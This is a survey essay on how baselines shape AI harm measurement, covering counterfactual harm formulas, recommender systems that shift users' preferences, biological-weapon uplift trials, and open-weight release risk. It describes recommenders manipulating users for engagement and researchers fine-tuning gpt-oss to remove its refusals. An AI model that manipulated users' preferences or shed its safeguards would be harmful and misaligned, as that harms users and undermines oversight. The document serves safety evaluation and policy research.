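Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an algorithm that considers only survival rates would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

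Their formula for the harm of an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y*. Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility, or how good the result is for them. The default action is ā, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced for the same person. The formula takes each outcome the default might have produced, works out how much better it would have been, and weights the difference by its probability. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero. Averaging over everything that might follow from a gives the expected harm before anyone acts. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

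Applying this to the two treatments requires a model of individual patients. Richens and colleagues assume that half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2, with the three traits independent of each other. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived under the default.

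If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because every robust patient survives it. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total. It also saves more of the patients who would have died without treatment (40% of the total, compared with 30% for treatment 1), so the survival rates are equal.

Now suppose the default is treatment 2, the hospital's standard care. A doctor who gives treatment 1 instead harms the patients who are not robust, are resistant to treatment 1 and are not allergic to treatment 2. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 harms nobody, because the formula now compares it with itself.

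| Default action | Harm from no treatment | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

A doctor who wants to minimise harm without lowering the survival rate should choose treatment 1 under the default in the first row and treatment 2 under the default in the last row, even though the patients and the drugs are the same.

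The figures also depend on the assumption that the traits are independent, which an ordinary trial can't check because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on another treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 would harm nobody if no robust patient were allergic, and 20% of patients if every allergic patient were robust, but the survival rates would be the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues accept that calculating harm requires a causal model as well as outcome statistics, though they note that an analyst without a full model can still calculate an upper bound on harm.

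They leave the default to the analyst, just as researchers choose the control treatment in a trial, but argue that the question usually implies one. If a passer-by with no duty of care doesn't treat a patient who then dies, the implied default is no treatment, so the passer-by has harmed nobody. If a doctor gives nothing when guidelines require treatment 1, the implied default is treatment 1. Similarly, someone who keeps the golf clubs instead of giving them as a present they never owed does no harm, but a shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for does. This approach handles failures to help by letting duties set the baseline, as in Wertheimer's account of threats.

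Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the analyst count only some of an action's effects. Suppose a thief robs a man whom a second thief would otherwise have robbed a moment later. To find the direct harm, the analyst imagines that the first thief held back and that the second still did nothing. But when someone shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture, Richens and colleagues count every effect, including the prevention of the torture, and find no harm. They show that a robbery that prevents a bigger robbery has the same causal structure as the shooting, so the analyst has to decide which effects matter as well as which default to use.

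### Agents that maximise expected utility

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the person's utility:

V = U − λh

The larger λ is, the more benefit the agent requires in return for causing harm. They tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data, with a zero dose as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the top of the range, giving up 2% of the drug's effect reduced the expected harm by 90%.

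Penalising risk gives different results from penalising harm. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the original $80. An assistant that penalises variance never takes the free $10, however risk-averse it is, and cancels the investment once its aversion is high enough. It treats market losses that would have happened anyway like losses it caused. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, takes the $10 if λ is above about 12. Below that it multiplies the investment by 20, so a mild aversion to harm doesn't make it cautious.

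The paper's main theorems concern "factual objectives", which score an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, without estimating what would otherwise have happened. Expected utility and most rewards used in machine learning are examples. An action is "strictly harmful" if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that for every factual objective, the link between actions and outcomes can change in a way that makes a policy maximising the objective strictly harmful. Retraining the agent in the new environment wouldn't prevent this. The proof assumes that the person cares about outcomes as well as about which action the agent takes, and that the agent has at least two options besides the default. If the agent maximises the person's own expected utility, one option besides the default is enough. An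 agent that maximises expected V, with λ above zero, never chooses a strictly harmful action.

The theorems show that such an environment exists, but not how likely an agent is to encounter it. For an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility, the failure also requires an exact tie in expected utility, because the agent would already have chosen the less harmful alternative if it scored higher. This agent may therefore pick treatment 2 because it is indifferent between the two treatments, which is less alarming than accepting a worse result for the patient. The harm also depends on the default, since treatment 2 is strictly harmful when the default is no treatment, while treatment 1 is strictly harmful when the default is treatment 2.

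### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that they use as the standard. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a definition of causation by Halpern that lets the analyst keep some facts as they actually were. In the Batman case, the cannonball did not kill him. If the analyst keeps that fact and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

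Under the default utility, Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect any and not having them is the default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues treat tipping in the same way. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. These defaults combine what usually happens with what a person is entitled to, two readings that give different answers in Nozick's slave example.

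A default utility also avoids a problem with default actions. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to the guidelines, and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the prescription with itself and gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that nobody has to use that default, and that the natural comparison is with no treatment.

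In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern assess the two treatments by taking being cured as the default and considering all the alternatives together. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. By their method, treating nobody would harm the patients who die but whom at least one of the treatments would have saved, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46% of patients. Richens and colleagues object in turn to blaming treatment 1 for the deaths of patients who needed treatment 2. They argue that in medicine, people would usually call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful.

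Changing the default utility can also reverse a recommendation. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either restores full health (utility 1) or kills the patient (utility 0). Suppose the chance of death is 10%. If full health is the default, the medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and the surgery 0.1. But a patient who has lived with the medication for years may regard 0.5 as normal. With that default, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so continuing the medication is now less harmful.

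Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting the default. They say that reasonable people can disagree about it, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do, but it misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the more accurate system. Under the definition, their disagreement is about the default, but a court or regulator would still have to decide which default applies.

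The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its rules allow the driver ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence without alerting the driver, who is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and the collision. On that view, the car harmed the driver relative to a default of no injury, but it did not do him "strict harm", because the collision would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues limit that term to cases where the alternative would not have been worse. The driver adds a third option, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the vehicle safely. If he is right, the car did him strict harm.

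Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to defining harm by a default utility. Someone steals a man's only dollar, and a colleague gives him another out of pity. If the default is having one dollar, the man ends up no worse off than the default, so under this definition the theft did no harm. To count it as harm, the analyst would have to set the default above anything the man ever had.

### Manipulation and "natural" preferences

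Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see, can change what their users want. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to do so, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. But people's preferences also change without any recommender, so to detect manipulation, an assessor needs to know which changes would have happened anyway.

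Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would have preferred to compare a recommender's users with people who knew about all the available content and chose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a feed of random items instead. The paper calls the preference changes that occur with this feed "natural preference shifts".

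Their method trains a neural network on records of which items users saw and which they chose, to estimate how a user's preferences will develop. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because the records don't include preferences. Before deploying a new recommender, the researchers simulate the same users with it and with the random feed. They score the items chosen under the new recommender according to the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have had with the random feed. A penalised recommender learns to maximise the sum of the three scores, weighted equally.

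Real preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the preference range, which created an incentive for a recommender to shift users' preferences toward those regions. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories. A short-sighted recommender optimizes only for immediate reward, while a long-term one also optimizes for later rewards.

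| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term system is the best of the four by the usual measure, engagement under current preferences, but the worst when judged by the preferences its users would have had with a random feed. Penalising it reduces engagement by about 30% and raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum, the rise shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. A more useful result is that the method still worked when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated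 users. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

In the simulation, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one where the unpenalised recommenders pushed them. An assessor who used initial preferences as the baseline would therefore flag the random feed. But that baseline makes every change of mind suspect, and Carroll and colleagues call it very crude.

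### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) address the problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They apply the inaction baseline to a person's mind. By their definition, a system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the ways their preferences might develop, compared with a policy of always doing nothing.

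In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then rate each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him gives a positive total by the third step. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents the conversion, but if Bob starts as a believer, the system will try to keep him one. Scoring by his natural preferences, those he would have if the system did nothing, avoids both problems in this case.

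Judging a system by a person's natural preferences, the ones they would have developed without it, fails in another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left alone he would never pursue it and would go on wanting it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate the life. A system that scores outcomes by Derek's natural preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, because he would still want to be a poet if he had never tried it. Natural development can also go badly, and a system that takes it as the standard gives up on helping people do better. That is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

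The 2024 paper compares eight such objectives. Each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious requires that the person would rate the system's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the risk of privileging inaction. They also point out that the mathematics can't determine which preferences deserve trust. If the example involved piano lessons that Bob disliked at first and later loved, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, but many people would trust his later preferences.

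A more radical objection is that no neutral course of preference change exists. Someone who stops using a recommender still picks up tastes from friends, advertisers and newspaper editors, and may switch to another app. Calling the result "natural" treats those influences as neutral, much as the *Lochner* court treated market wages on Sunstein's reading. Carroll and colleagues don't go this far. They accept that a do-nothing policy is hard to pin down in practice, but still find it useful for theoretical analysis, and they think designers should be especially cautious about influence where it is hardest to specify. Even if the objection is right, an assessor can measure how a recommender changes people compared with a named alternative, such as a random feed. But deciding whether the difference is manipulation would then require a separate judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

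## Control groups in studies of AI and biological weapons

To learn whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers run uplift studies. They randomly assign people to groups, called arms, and give everyone the same task. Some people work with a model, and those in the control arm work without it. The study needs a control arm because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the model. With enough participants, random assignment should even out the other differences between the arms. Researchers read the remaining difference in results as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools in the comparison group. Developers then treat uplift as evidence of the risk the model adds.

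The control arm is necessary because people are bad at guessing what others can do unaided. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers had expected beginners to find one of the tasks, growing cells, difficult without a mentor, but 55.3% of participants who had only the internet succeeded, compared with 68.8% of those who also had AI models. Without a control arm, someone could have credited the models with the full 68.8%.

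### Studies of written plans

Two studies from early 2024 found little uplift. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one biology course, according to The Decoder. The company randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and did not consider the result conclusive.

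In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave about a dozen small teams seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack on paper, with or without a language model. RAND, the research institute that published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and Mouton and colleagues thought that the teams' different skills and approaches probably mattered more than access to a model. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI's own study used a research version of GPT-4. Because these safeguards were in place, RAND's null result is weak evidence about what someone could do after getting round them.

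By May 2025 the results were less reassuring. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. A second group also had Claude Opus 4, and a third had the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors. But Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy required stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Few other developers had comparable evidence. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's tally of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial.

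### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Novices gain a great deal from AI on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the task sets, and novices with models outperformed them on three.

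Hong and colleagues found much less benefit in the laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Seventy-six had only the internet. The other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Five people in the internet group did (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%).

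The AI arm did better on other measures. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had started. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, and the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

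The main result is uncertain because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. (A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used a similar design but had no more than ten participants.)

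### Ratios and percentage points

Researchers can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points, and the choice can reverse how models rank. The table begins with two invented models. Model A helps with a hard task and model B with an easier one.

| Comparison | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 points |
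| Model B (invented) | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4, written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, written plan | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Mid-2025 models, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
| Mid-2025 models, core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

Model A raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, and model B raises it from 60% to 66%, so model A looks more dangerous by ratio and model B looks more dangerous by percentage points. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Model B cuts failures from 40% to 34%, a fall of 15%, while model A cuts them from 95% to 90%, a fall of about 5%. The difference in percentage points is the same either way.

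Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many extra attempts would succeed. If 100 people attempted each task, model A would add five successes and model B six. The estimate also depends on how many people would try. If 1,000 beginners attempted model A's task and 10 specialists attempted model B's, model A would add 50 successes and model B fewer than one.

Ratios are more useful when the task in the trial is much easier than the real one. Nobody would expect Opus 4 to add 38 percentage points to the chance that a real attack succeeds. An analyst might assume that the ratio carries over, so that a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 2.5 in 10,000, but the trial can't test this. Modest ratios can also compound. If an attack required three independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple.

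The control group's score limits how high the ratio can go. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been four times as high. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, that threshold was also out of reach, because a perfect score would have produced a difference of 0.75. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, above the acceptable limit. In a group of 8 to 10 people, a three-point change could easily be due to chance.

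If everyone in the control group fails, the ratio has no meaningful value, yet this may be the most worrying case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is not very worried by a figure like 1.42, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries more about much larger speedups, perhaps tenfold or more, and most about AI that lets people do things they could not do before.

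### Comparing with the internet alone

Anthropic has argued that researchers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", meaning the internet. This comparison suits decisions about AI as a whole, such as whether the current generation of models needs strong safeguards.

Search engines now show AI-written answers alongside their results, so a control participant with internet access can get help from a model without visiting a chatbot. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the network and on each device to block these answers and AI companies' websites. They also lent participants laptops and phones, blocked messaging, and told them not to study the tasks at home. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

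A larger leak could make a model look safer than it is. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit, the control group's rate becomes 25%. The measured difference then falls from 20 percentage points to 15, and the ratio from 2.0 to 1.6.

Strictly blocking AI tools avoids this bias but makes the control arm less like everyday life. By the summer of 2025, an ordinary person looking something up could already get an AI-written answer, so participants in the internet arm worked in conditions closer to those before such tools spread. Their results are the right baseline for measuring what AI has added in total, but not for estimating what a new model would add for someone who already has today's search engines and chatbots.

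### Comparing with older models

To estimate how much a new model adds to the risk, the control group needs access to the AI that people can already use. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group but only 1.5 times as high as those with Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the two models together, so Sonnet 4 was not an existing alternative. The 1.5 ratio would still matter to a company deciding whether to sell Opus 4 alongside Sonnet 4.

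In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that included both kinds of comparison. Biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average.

| Comparison | Average fatal errors | Result with Mythos Preview (4.3 errors) |
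|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 2.3 fewer |
| Biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.3 fewer |
| Mythos Preview working without a biologist | 4.0 | 0.3 more |
| Anthropic's standard for a notable result | Below 1.8 | More than 2.5 too many |

Anthropic also found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only group of six. The improvement therefore looks large, moderate or absent depending on the row, and the standard in the last row doesn't depend on any control group. Trial conditions may explain the difference between the two Opus models, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had three. Anthropic's stated baseline for uplift was the tools of 2023, so the comparisons with the Opus groups were supplementary.

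The row for Mythos Preview working alone illustrates another difficulty: an arm in which people work with a model measures how well those particular people use it. Zhang likewise found that models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so someone who handed over more of the work might do better.

Using an older model as the baseline also assumes that an attacker could get the same help from it, but the public version may have safeguards that prevent this. If the control group uses a copy without those safeguards, its members will do better than real attackers could, and the new model will seem to add less than it does. Repeated comparisons with the previous model can also hide a gradual rise in risk, as in the invented example of ten successive releases. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change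 its assessment. Skipping them saves a great deal of work but relies on the earlier trials having measured the risk correctly.

### Comparing with experts

A company may also want to know whether a model can replace specialists who are hard to recruit. Anthropic's threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons depends on this. Expert performance is the natural baseline here, because a model could be much more useful than the internet and still be a poor substitute for a specialist.

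Whether a model outperforms experts depends on the test. Experts averaged 22.1% on a virology test that Anthropic used, and a model older than Opus 4 had already passed that score. But Opus 4 did better than experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

The results of a comparison also depend on the time and resources each side gets. Anthropic compared later models with 57 people on a task that involved predicting and designing genetic sequences. The people had two to three hours, and the models were limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. If so, the comparison may have underestimated what the model could do.

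In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing biologists with different training, all of whom had the model. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the others were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than any of the specialist pairs. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

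However, the study included no pairs working without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage was to begin with. The sample was also tiny. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans.

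The only baseline without AI was an estimate. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. The pairs took 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, which implies a speed-up of 20 to 48 times. In September, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, but such estimates need checking. In the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only novices to complete the core sequence, almost twice the share who did.

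Some newer trials included a control arm. In one exercise for Mythos 5, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but with only three people in the control arm, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change its average considerably.

### Novices and skilled users

Hong and colleagues point out that a null result for novices is weak evidence about skilled users. Someone with training can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and apply useful answers to familiar work. In the team's trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Novices with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right ones about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

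There is some evidence that training helps people get more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

Skilled people, however, have less room to improve if they would probably succeed without AI. For this reason, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups trying to produce known weapons. Mowshowitz objects that making such work much easier still matters. A study that measured only success rates would miss this effect. If AI raised a team's chance of success from 95% to 96% and let it finish in a tenth of the time, the measured uplift would be one percentage point, even though the team could now make several attempts in the time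 it once needed for one. Among novices too, those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a benefit that the main result did not show.

The trials of skilled users described here all graded written work, the kind of task on which novices also gained most. Zhang's novices became about four times as accurate on tasks done at a computer, while novices working in a laboratory gained much less. Biologists with years of bench experience might not see the same drop in benefit from AI, but testing this would require a laboratory trial with trained participants.

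## Releasing open-weight models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets through training. The developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even if every website removed such files, people would still have copies on their own machines. They can fine-tune the model (train it further) until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then share the altered version, all without the developer seeing it. A company that keeps its weights private can block an abusive customer or withdraw the model, and it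 can still publish the weights later.

Some researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both observations were true, but neither showed how much risk the models added. By 2024, much of the argument was therefore about this added, or marginal, risk.

### A six-step framework

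*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should work through six steps. The example here is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email for one victim.

1. **Identify the threat.** Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how?
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Criminals already write such emails by hand.
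3. **Describe the existing defences.** Mail filters and operating systems already stop many of them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** An email that a filter would catch whoever wrote it adds little, whereas a flood that overwhelms the filter adds a lot.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use AI too, for example to build better filters.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

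Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six studies could not, by themselves, show that open models had increased the risk to society, but added that the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people with no skill produce them, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

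They also remarked that the baseline can be a hypothetical alternative rather than the status quo, such as releasing the same model only through an API. That comparison requires examining how well the API's safeguards work, because people get around those too. For instance, the developer of a closed model can watch for someone using it to hunt for security flaws, but may not be able to tell a criminal from a security engineer.

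### The NTIA report

A 2023 executive order required the US government to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024 and based it on marginal risk. Most commenters agreed with that choice, including Meta and Microsoft but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

NTIA's definition is strict. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

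- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

A risk has to meet all three conditions, so the definition in effect uses whichever baseline makes the new model look least dangerous. For example, an open model might add two percentage points to the chance of some harm compared with search engines, one point compared with a closed release, and nothing compared with open models already in circulation. Its marginal risk would then be zero. NTIA considered the last condition most relevant to proposals for restricting releases, because a restriction cannot recall weights that people already have. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models is not enough to make distributing an unsafe model wise.

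NTIA recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release. In its fact sheet, NTIA still recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence of harm, but it relied on the monitors noticing a dangerous trend in earlier models before one that was too dangerous was released.

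### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of safety if an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it.

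The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

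The comparison group consisted of three rival open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open rivals | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making biological weapons | Too close to call | Lower |
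| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Clearly higher | Lower |

The fine-tuned model beat human experts on some written questions but did worse than them at debugging protocols. It scored below o3 on all the cybersecurity tests, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

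Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They also compared gpt-oss with o3 and found it mostly weaker. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. If gpt-oss had crossed that threshold, finding that rival models were just as capable would have been much less reassuring.

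Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser but did neither for the rival models, although they used tricks to get past the rivals' refusals. The study therefore compared the most dangerous version of OpenAI's model with ordinary versions of the others, which probably made gpt-oss look worse. Equal treatment would most likely have raised the rivals' scores and narrowed the gap, but it could not have shown whether gpt-oss was easier to misuse at the same level of capability. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor, so it might reach people who could not run a bigger one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they treated test scores as the only thing that matters.

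OpenAI would have had a harder time saying that gpt-oss added almost nothing if it had released the same weights a couple of months earlier. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and adding these two is what supported the finding of no significant advance. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran separate tests, finished before those models appeared and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above R1-0528.

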